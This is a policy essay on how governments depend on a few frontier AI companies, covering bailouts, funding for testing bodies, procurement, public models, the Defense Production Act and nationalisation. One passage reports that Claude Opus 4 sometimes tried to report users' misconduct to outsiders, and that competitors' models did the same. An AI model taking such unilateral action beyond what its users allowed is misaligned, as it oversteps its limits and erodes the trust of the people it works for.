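The US government did something similar for General Motors (GM) and Chrysler. In December 2008, President George W. Bush offered them $17.4 billion in loans from a fund that Congress had created for the banking crisis. The Obama administration rejected their recovery plans in March 2009, forced out GM's chief executive, Rick Wagoner, and took both companies through bankruptcy.

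GM filed for bankruptcy on June 1, 2009, and by July 10 a new company had bought its best assets. The old shareholders lost almost everything. Bondholders, whom GM owed about $27 billion, received 10% of the new company and rights to buy more. The US government received about 61%, and a health fund for retired workers received 17.5%. GM also closed factories and dropped brands such as Pontiac. The Treasury backed GM's warranties during the crisis so that customers would keep buying its cars.

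The Treasury put about $80 billion into the car industry, including the companies' finance arms, and recovered about $70.5 billion. It lost roughly $9.3 billion, or about 12% of what it put in. That figure doesn't count the jobs and tax revenue that the rescue saved, or any effect on whether later companies expected to be rescued. Chrysler had already received federal loan guarantees in 1980, so a company can need help again even after a successful rescue.

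An AI company would be harder to rescue this way than GM because its assets lose value faster. *The AI Infrastructure Revenue Gap* (Kshirsagar and Chen, 2025) puts the useful life of AI chips at one to three years, while companies spread their cost over five or six. If that estimate is right, the chips would be poor security for a government loan. Researchers could also find new jobs during a bankruptcy, even one as short as GM's six weeks. However, another company could run a finished model with far fewer people than it takes to make cars.

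### Ruling out a rescue, or limiting it

Several American groups want politicians to rule out a bailout now. AI Now Institute's *Reject the Bailout for AI Firms* calls on the federal government to make clear that it will not tolerate one, and argues that a bailout has already begun. Its examples include government investments in AI companies, tax credits for data centres, export promotion, faster government adoption of AI, and the loan to restart a reactor at Three Mile Island.

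AI Now defines a bailout as support meant to prevent a collapse. Most of its examples are of support for a growing industry, so "subsidy" describes them better. But AI Now has a point about expectations. A government that has spent years promoting an industry will find it harder to convince lenders that it would let the industry fail.

In *RDP Calls for Closing the Door to Any Possibility of AI Bailout* (2026), the Revolving Door Project asks Democrats to reject public funds for an AI rescue under any circumstances. Hauser and Gyauch-Lewis argue in *An AI Bailout Will Be a ‘Which Side Are You On’ Moment* (2026) that voters in a crisis need to see officials putting them ahead of the rich. In *No Bailouts for Big Tech Billionaires*, a report for the Open Markets Institute, Sherer urges policymakers to prepare before the companies ask for help.

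Governments would be wise to prepare for an AI company's failure, but lenders may not believe an absolute ban on rescues. After the 2008 crisis, Congress passed a law meant to end bank bailouts. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, regulators still protected all its depositors, including those with deposits above the insurance limit, but not its shareholders.

A narrower promise would be easier to keep, because the government would not have to let an essential service stop in order to honour it. The rules could work like this:

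- The government pays only for services it has named in advance, and for a fixed period.
- Shareholders lose their money first, and existing lenders bear the remaining losses.
- The company repays the government's new loan before its older debts.
- A court sells or closes the rest of the business.

This would reduce moral hazard but not remove it. Lenders could still gain if public money kept the business valuable enough to sell, and officials would face pressure to add more services to the list. The rules would preserve only the company's current models. Training the next one could cost billions of dollars, and Congress could vote on that as a separate purchase if the government wanted to pay for it.

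## How could a state depend less on a few companies?

A state that relies on a few AI companies can buy from more companies, attach conditions to its funding, build its own computers and models, or use the law to compel the companies or take them over. None of these works well unless the government employs people who understand frontier AI. Most of them also leave the state relying on someone else, such as a cloud company, a chipmaker or the contractor that runs a public laboratory.

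### What governments lack

*Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, a November 2025 CNAS report by Egan, Michaels and Withers, calls AI risk "a public problem in private hands". The US government must protect national security, but a handful of companies employ most of the engineers and know what unreleased models can do. Private owners also hold almost 94% of the computing power in the United States.

The companies need the government's knowledge too. Judging whether a model could help someone build a nuclear weapon requires classified knowledge, so Anthropic has worked with the National Nuclear Security Administration since 2024 to test its models for this risk.

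The main American body for testing frontier models is CAISI, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology. The government recently renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimates the full cost of a technical employee there at about $350,000 a year. At that rate, the $10 million that Congress provided for fiscal 2026 would pay for fewer than 30 technical employees and no computing.

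Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has more than 100 technical staff by its own count, £66 million a year, and priority access to public supercomputers. In October 2026 the government promised it another £120 million, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). That is nearly twice its current annual budget.

Most people who have studied CAISI's budget think it is too small, but they disagree about how much money the centre needs. FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* covers a bill to make the centre permanent and the views of the bill's sponsor, Representative Jay Obernolte.

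| Budget or proposal | Amount per year |
| --- | --- |
| CAISI, fiscal 2026, from Congress | $10 million |
| Obernolte's bill, as it stood in July 2026 | $20 million |
| President's request for fiscal 2027 | $27 million |
| Egan and colleagues' recommendation | $59.2 million |
| IFP's estimate for all of CAISI's assigned tasks | $84 million |
| AISI's existing budget | £66 million (about $88 million) |
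| Obernolte's own estimate of the need | close to $100 million |

(IFP puts CAISI's current funding at $15 million because it counts part of a loan from another federal fund.) Even the largest figure is only half the ceiling of the Pentagon's 2025 agreement with Anthropic.

More money would pay for more tests and make them more accurate. A model often does better on a hard task if testers let it use more computing power, so a cheap test can make a dangerous model look safe. MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026) quotes AISI's warning that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive".

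Hiring is harder to fix because AI companies pay more than governments. Egan and colleagues found that the best-paid AI evaluation job in NIST's budget for fiscal 2025 paid $164,000, while OpenAI was offering evaluators between $200,000 and $370,000 plus shares. Britain's AISI pays staff below its senior leaders up to £145,000 (about $195,000), according to The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). Many of its staff turned down much higher pay at AI companies, so public service attracts some experts. But a government that recruits people for short "tours of duty" still relies on companies to train them, and many may expect to return to those companies.

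Neither body has a legal right to see unreleased models. In April 2026 Anthropic gave AISI access to Mythos, and AISI published its findings six days after the announcement. Weeks later, according to IFP, the American agency that protects critical infrastructure still had no access. AISI describes its access to developers' methods as privileged, but The New York Times reports that the companies do not tell AISI how they train their top models.

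Companies may also share less as their models become more dangerous. Anthropic drew criticism when it disclosed that Claude Opus 4 sometimes tried to report users' misconduct to outsiders, though later tests found similar behaviour in competitors' models. Egan and colleagues also cite a report that lawyers advised one developer against helping the government test for chemical, biological and nuclear risks, because the results might expose the company to lawsuits or regulation.

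Politics can also undo a government's technical capacity. In April 2026 the White House removed CAISI's new director, Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, after four days. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* links this partly to the administration's hostility to Anthropic. Burns's replacement resigned within months. In June, Senator Budd's office asked the White House about reports that it had told CAISI to stop publishing its tests of frontier models (*CAISI Letter*, 2026). CAISI had stopped publishing them by November, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). However, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists an assessment of a Chinese model released in mid-June, so the halt may have come later or not applied to Chinese models at first.

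The administration also planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). Supporters told ABC News that closer ties could bring the centre more prominence and money, while critics fear that officials will soften findings to suit the industry. If the centre keeps its test results secret, Congress and the public will depend on the companies' word as much as before, even though the White House will depend on it less.

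IFP suggests a new foundation through which industry and charities could support NIST's work. This would help with money and staff, but if the companies NIST tests contributed, NIST would depend on them for part of its funding. Money from Congress avoids this problem.

### Buying from several suppliers

A government can reduce its dependence on a few companies by changing how it buys AI, without building anything itself. The Pentagon replaced Claude quickly, which suggests that this works for ordinary tasks.

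A second supplier helps only if the same event would not stop both. Suppose each of two AI companies has a 5% chance of failing its customer in a given year, for unrelated reasons. The chance that both fail is 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25%. Now suppose that both rent machines from the same cloud company, which has a 1% chance of a failure that takes both offline. The total rises to

0.01 + 0.99 × 0.0025 = 1.25%.

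The cloud company now accounts for four-fifths of the risk. Adding a third AI company on the same cloud would lower the total risk only to about 1%, while moving one of the first two to another cloud would remove most of it. A buyer therefore needs to know which companies its suppliers depend on.

Switching is cheaper if the agency has prepared for it. The agency can own its data and instructions, and connect its software through an interface that accepts several models. But two models can respond differently to the same instruction, so staff still have to test the replacement. Tests based on the agency's real work would save the most time here. According to NIST, CAISI has agreed to help the General Services Administration, which buys for other agencies, evaluate AI when it makes purchases.

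A contract can also require the supplier to keep the service running for a fixed period after either side ends the deal. A stronger contract would require the company to leave a copy of the model's weights with a third party, which would release it if the company failed or withdrew. Software buyers have long done this with source code. The copy would have the same limits as any stored model, and the company would probably charge more because each extra copy increases the risk of theft.

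Bowne's thesis considers the companies' side of the problem and recommends more collaborative contracts. It applies social exchange theory, which holds that people stay in a relationship when they expect it to be worth more than the alternatives. Bowne concludes that AI companies prefer contracts that they can negotiate, that the Pentagon awards quickly, and that both sides can revise as the work develops. The main tool is the "other transaction", an agreement outside most ordinary procurement rules. The military would depend less on each company if more companies were willing to sell to it.

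The thesis gives good evidence of what companies want, but it does not test whether such contracts give the military a more secure supply. Bowne finished it in February 2023, before the Pentagon relied on large language models. The Pentagon's 2025 agreement with Anthropic was an other transaction, but it did not prevent the dispute over military uses. Flexible contracts may even make hold-up more likely, because they leave more to later negotiation.

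The remedy is an agreement that is flexible about the technical work but precise about how disputes are handled. The standard disputes clause in ordinary federal contracts requires a supplier to keep working until a claim is settled, but the parties to an "other transaction" can write their own rule. They could, for instance, appoint a small panel with security clearances to decide whether a planned use breaks a limit, and agree on what happens in the meantime. Bowne also recommends that the Pentagon work with industry, universities and other countries to develop an ethical framework, which could define terms such as "mass surveillance" in advance.

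A panel would help little in an emergency that lasts minutes. The most urgent disputes would go to whichever side the contract favours while the panel deliberates, so the government and the company would probably negotiate hardest over the clause that sets this default.

### Conditions on public money

A government that pays for a factory or guarantees a loan can set conditions instead of asking for shares. It could require an AI company to protect its model weights from theft, admit public evaluators, return the money if it misses deadlines, or keep important assets in the country.

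A company will accept conditions on government funding only if the money is worth more to it than the conditions cost. If a developer expected $40 million in profit from a $200 million contract, it would refuse to delay a new model to win the contract if the delay cost $500 million. A government guarantee that lowered the interest rate on $10 billion of the developer's debt by three percentage points would save it $300 million a year, so the government could ask for much more in return. American public money goes mostly to chipmakers, so conditions have the least influence over model developers, the companies to which evaluators most need access.

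The CHIPS Act is the main test of such conditions. Companies that take its money may not materially expand chip production in China and a few other countries for ten years, with exceptions for older kinds of chip. If a company breaks this rule, the Commerce Department can demand the whole award back. Companies that received more than $150 million also generally had to share unexpectedly high returns with the government, up to 75% of the award.

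Paying in stages seems to have worked, since the companies GAO studied finished their early milestones before the contractual deadlines. The effect of the limit on expansion in China is much harder to judge, because American export controls had already stopped companies from sending advanced chipmaking tools there without a licence. A company that stayed out of China may have been following the controls, the grant condition or its own commercial interest.

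Demanding money back is a weak threat when the government badly wants the project. Suppose it has paid $2 billion towards a factory that is late but would be worth $5 billion to national security once finished. If reclaiming the money would stop construction, doing so would leave the government worse off, and the company knows this. A threat to withhold the next payment is more credible. In the Intel deal, the government gave up its claims to both repayment and a share of profits.

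A government can also hold a power for decades without using it. In 1980 Congress let federal agencies force the owner of an invention made with public research money to license it to others in some circumstances, such as when the owner was not meeting a health need. Over the next four decades, agencies received several requests to use this power and granted none.

If funding contracts required AI companies to admit evaluators, the government would no longer rely on the companies' goodwill for access, but it would need enough staff to use that access. Companies could also avoid the requirement by refusing the money, which the richest developers could most easily afford to do. Limits on moving assets abroad reduce the risk that another state gains control of those assets, but the government remains just as dependent on the company that owns them.

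### Public computing and public models

Ganesh Sitaraman and Alex Pascal make the broadest argument for public provision in *The National Security Case for Public AI* (2024), a Vanderbilt University paper. They want the government to own some computing, data and models, and to employ the people who build and run them. They also want it to regulate the private AI industry more like a public utility.

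The argument for a public AI developer is that relying on a few powerful suppliers is dangerous. They can raise prices, innovate less and expect a rescue if they fail, and their business abroad may conflict with American security. Defence contracting gives some support for this concern. The number of large American aerospace and defence contractors fell from 51 in the 1990s to 5, and the Pentagon has warned about the loss of competition. A public developer would give the government an alternative, and its engineers could tell officials when a contractor was overcharging or exaggerating.

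A public model doesn't have to be the best to make a state less dependent on a few companies. If a government's own model can do a job adequately, private suppliers can't demand as much for doing it better. Several European public models failed to win over the public, but a public model wouldn't need to, because the government could use it for its own work.

The main objections to a public AI developer are cost and pay. It would need to build a new model every year or so and compete for the same engineers that CAISI struggles to hire. Congress could also cut the developer's budget after a single election. These objections are much stronger against a public frontier model than against a smaller model that sorts documents or checks code on government machines.

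Switzerland has shown that public institutions can build a smaller AI model. In September 2025, two federal universities and the national supercomputing centre released Apertus, an open-weight model with versions of 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. They also published the training methods and data sources, which most companies keep secret. Anyone can inspect or adapt Apertus without a company's permission. But the team still relied on Nvidia chips to train it, and at release it was less capable than the leading models.

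American projects rely on private companies more directly. In August 2025 the National Science Foundation promised $75 million for a non-profit institute to build open AI models for science, and Nvidia promised another $77 million. The foundation also leads a pilot programme that has given hundreds of research projects access to computing, data and models. Companies provided much of this, with Nvidia pledging $30 million in computing and software and Microsoft $20 million in cloud credits. Kelley (2026) reports in *The National Science Foundation is building out the government’s AI research infrastructure* that a new centre is meant to widen researchers' access to computing.

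President Trump launched a larger effort, the Genesis Mission, by executive order in November 2025. He told the Department of Energy to connect its national laboratories' supercomputers, scientific data, AI models and automated laboratories in one platform. The department had to list at least 20 scientific challenges and show the platform working on at least one of them within 270 days (by about August 21, 2026).

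So far it has visibly delivered mostly partners and plans for machines. In December 2025 the department announced agreements with 24 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia. Its laboratories are also getting new supercomputers through partnerships with chipmakers. At Oak Ridge in Tennessee, for example, AMD and its partners were to supply machines and capital, the department was to host the machines, and both sides were to share the computing power. NIST (2026) joined in August with two efforts, on manufacturing and critical infrastructure, which it described as still to come. None of this shows whether scientists have made discoveries they could not have made by renting the same models and machines.

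Funding is another weak point. *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research* (Kovac, 2026) reports that the pledge came while overall federal research funding was due to fall in 2027. If AI money replaces other research money, laboratories may have better tools but fewer scientists to use them.

Genesis gives the government more control over its data and what its laboratories study, but not an independent source of frontier models or chips. Free services can deepen a state's dependence on the companies that provide them. Britain's new AI Biosecurity Lab is to receive £100 million of public money and up to £200 million in credits for OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, according to HM Treasury. The lab's scientists will build their methods around those models, and it may have to pay full price once the credits run out.

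A public institution with permanent engineers would avoid some of this dependence. FAS's *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda* proposes creating one at the Commerce Department and strengthening CAISI. The laboratory would still buy chips from the same few companies, but its staff could compare models and move work between them, which would be hard for a laboratory that relied on one company's credits.

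### What the Defense Production Act permits

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950, during the Korean War. It gives the president three kinds of power that matter for AI:

- **Priority orders.** The government can require a company to accept an order for national defence and fill it before other customers' orders. A person who wilfully refuses risks a fine of up to $10,000 or a year in prison.
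- **Finance.** The government can use loans, purchases and other payments to expand production that defence needs.
- **Information.** Section 705 lets the government study an industry and demand records from companies. Egan and colleagues count 17 such industry studies between 2018 and 2024.

A priority order would work best for ordinary computing. If a cloud company already rents out the kind of machines the Pentagon needs, the order moves the Pentagon to the front of the queue. It is far less clear that the government could use the law to make Anthropic supply Claude without its usage limits, as Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to do in February 2026.

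The Commerce Department's rules let a company reject a priority order if the buyer won't accept its regular terms of sale, or if it doesn't supply the item. Anthropic could have argued that its limits were regular terms and that it didn't sell an unrestricted Claude. The government could have answered that it wanted the same model under a different licence. That answer would be weaker if Anthropic had to retrain Claude to remove refusals, because the government would then be ordering a new product. Hegseth excluded the company instead of issuing a priority order, so the dispute produced no court ruling on this question.

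People also disagree about using the Act to demand information. In October 2023 President Biden used it to require regular reports from developers of the most powerful models, including the results of safety tests and how they protected model weights. Critics objected that Biden was using a defence law for peacetime regulation when there was no urgent need and Congress was already paying attention to AI. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. A single demand for records after a serious incident would be easier to defend than permanent reporting by a whole industry.

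Most of the Act also expires unless Congress renews it, and those parts lapsed on September 30, 2025. Congress had not renewed them a month later, according to Egan and colleagues. They recommend that the government compare the Act with other legal powers before relying on it, and plan now for compulsory testing and reporting in case voluntary sharing breaks down. They also support a bill to protect AI workers who report dangers to the government. Such protection would cost little and give officials a source of information that managers don't control.

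Compulsory reporting would remove the government's dependence on a company's willingness to share what it knows. Compulsory supply would reduce that dependence much less, because the company's engineers would still run the service and train the next model, and the government couldn't easily force the company to put its best people on the work.

### The case for and against nationalisation

Nationalisation would go further than a minority stake, since the government would own the developers and direct their research. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that the US government would take charge of the most advanced AI work by about 2028. He argued that private companies could not protect their models from Chinese spies, and that a few chief executives should not make the decisions about such a powerful technology. He expected a looser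 arrangement than full ownership, closer to the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin.

Putting the American developers under one owner could also stop them from racing one another. In the 2013 model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, teams cut safety to stay ahead of close rivals. With six equally promising teams that consider a rival's victory as bad as a disaster, the average chance of disaster is 86%. If five of them merge into one team that is no more capable than any one of them was, the chance falls to 67%.

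Most of this gain disappears if nationalisation makes the remaining rivalry more bitter. With six companies and an enmity of 0.5 instead of 1, the average chance of disaster is about 72%. If the merger turns a commercial contest into one between two states and raises the enmity to 1, the chance falls only to 67%. China could also respond by merging its own developers or spending more, which the model leaves out.

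Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson weighed these effects in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) and leaned against a single project. They were unsure whether it would reduce racing or improve security, but thought it would concentrate too much power. A president who controlled the only frontier developer could use it against political opponents, with no competing company to refuse or to reveal what was happening. This objection is serious because the government has already punished one AI company over limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons.

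Taking over the companies would also be enormously expensive, because the Constitution requires fair compensation when the government takes private property. The New York Times reported in May 2026 that Anthropic could soon be worth $900 billion, nearly five times the federal research budget for fiscal 2025. OpenAI would cost extra, and Google's developers would be hard to separate from the rest of the company. The president probably couldn't act alone. When President Truman seized the steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War, the Supreme Court ruled in 1952 that he needed authority from Congress.

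Congress has allowed such takeovers before. The federal government ran the country's railways from December 1917 until March 1920 to move troops and supplies in the First World War, then returned them to their owners. A railway keeps most of its value under new management because the track stays in place, but an AI developer could lose its researchers within weeks, and the government can't force them to stay. Many are foreign citizens, who might not get the security clearances that a national project would require.

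A state can own a technology and still depend on outside organisations, as the United States does with nuclear weapons. During the Second World War, the chemical company DuPont built and ran the government's plutonium reactors at Hanford, and the University of California managed Los Alamos. Contractors still run Los Alamos today, but the government owns the site and the weapons designs, so it can replace a contractor without losing them. A government that owned a model's weights and data centres could likewise replace the company running them, but it would still need skilled people to train the next model and chips to train it on.
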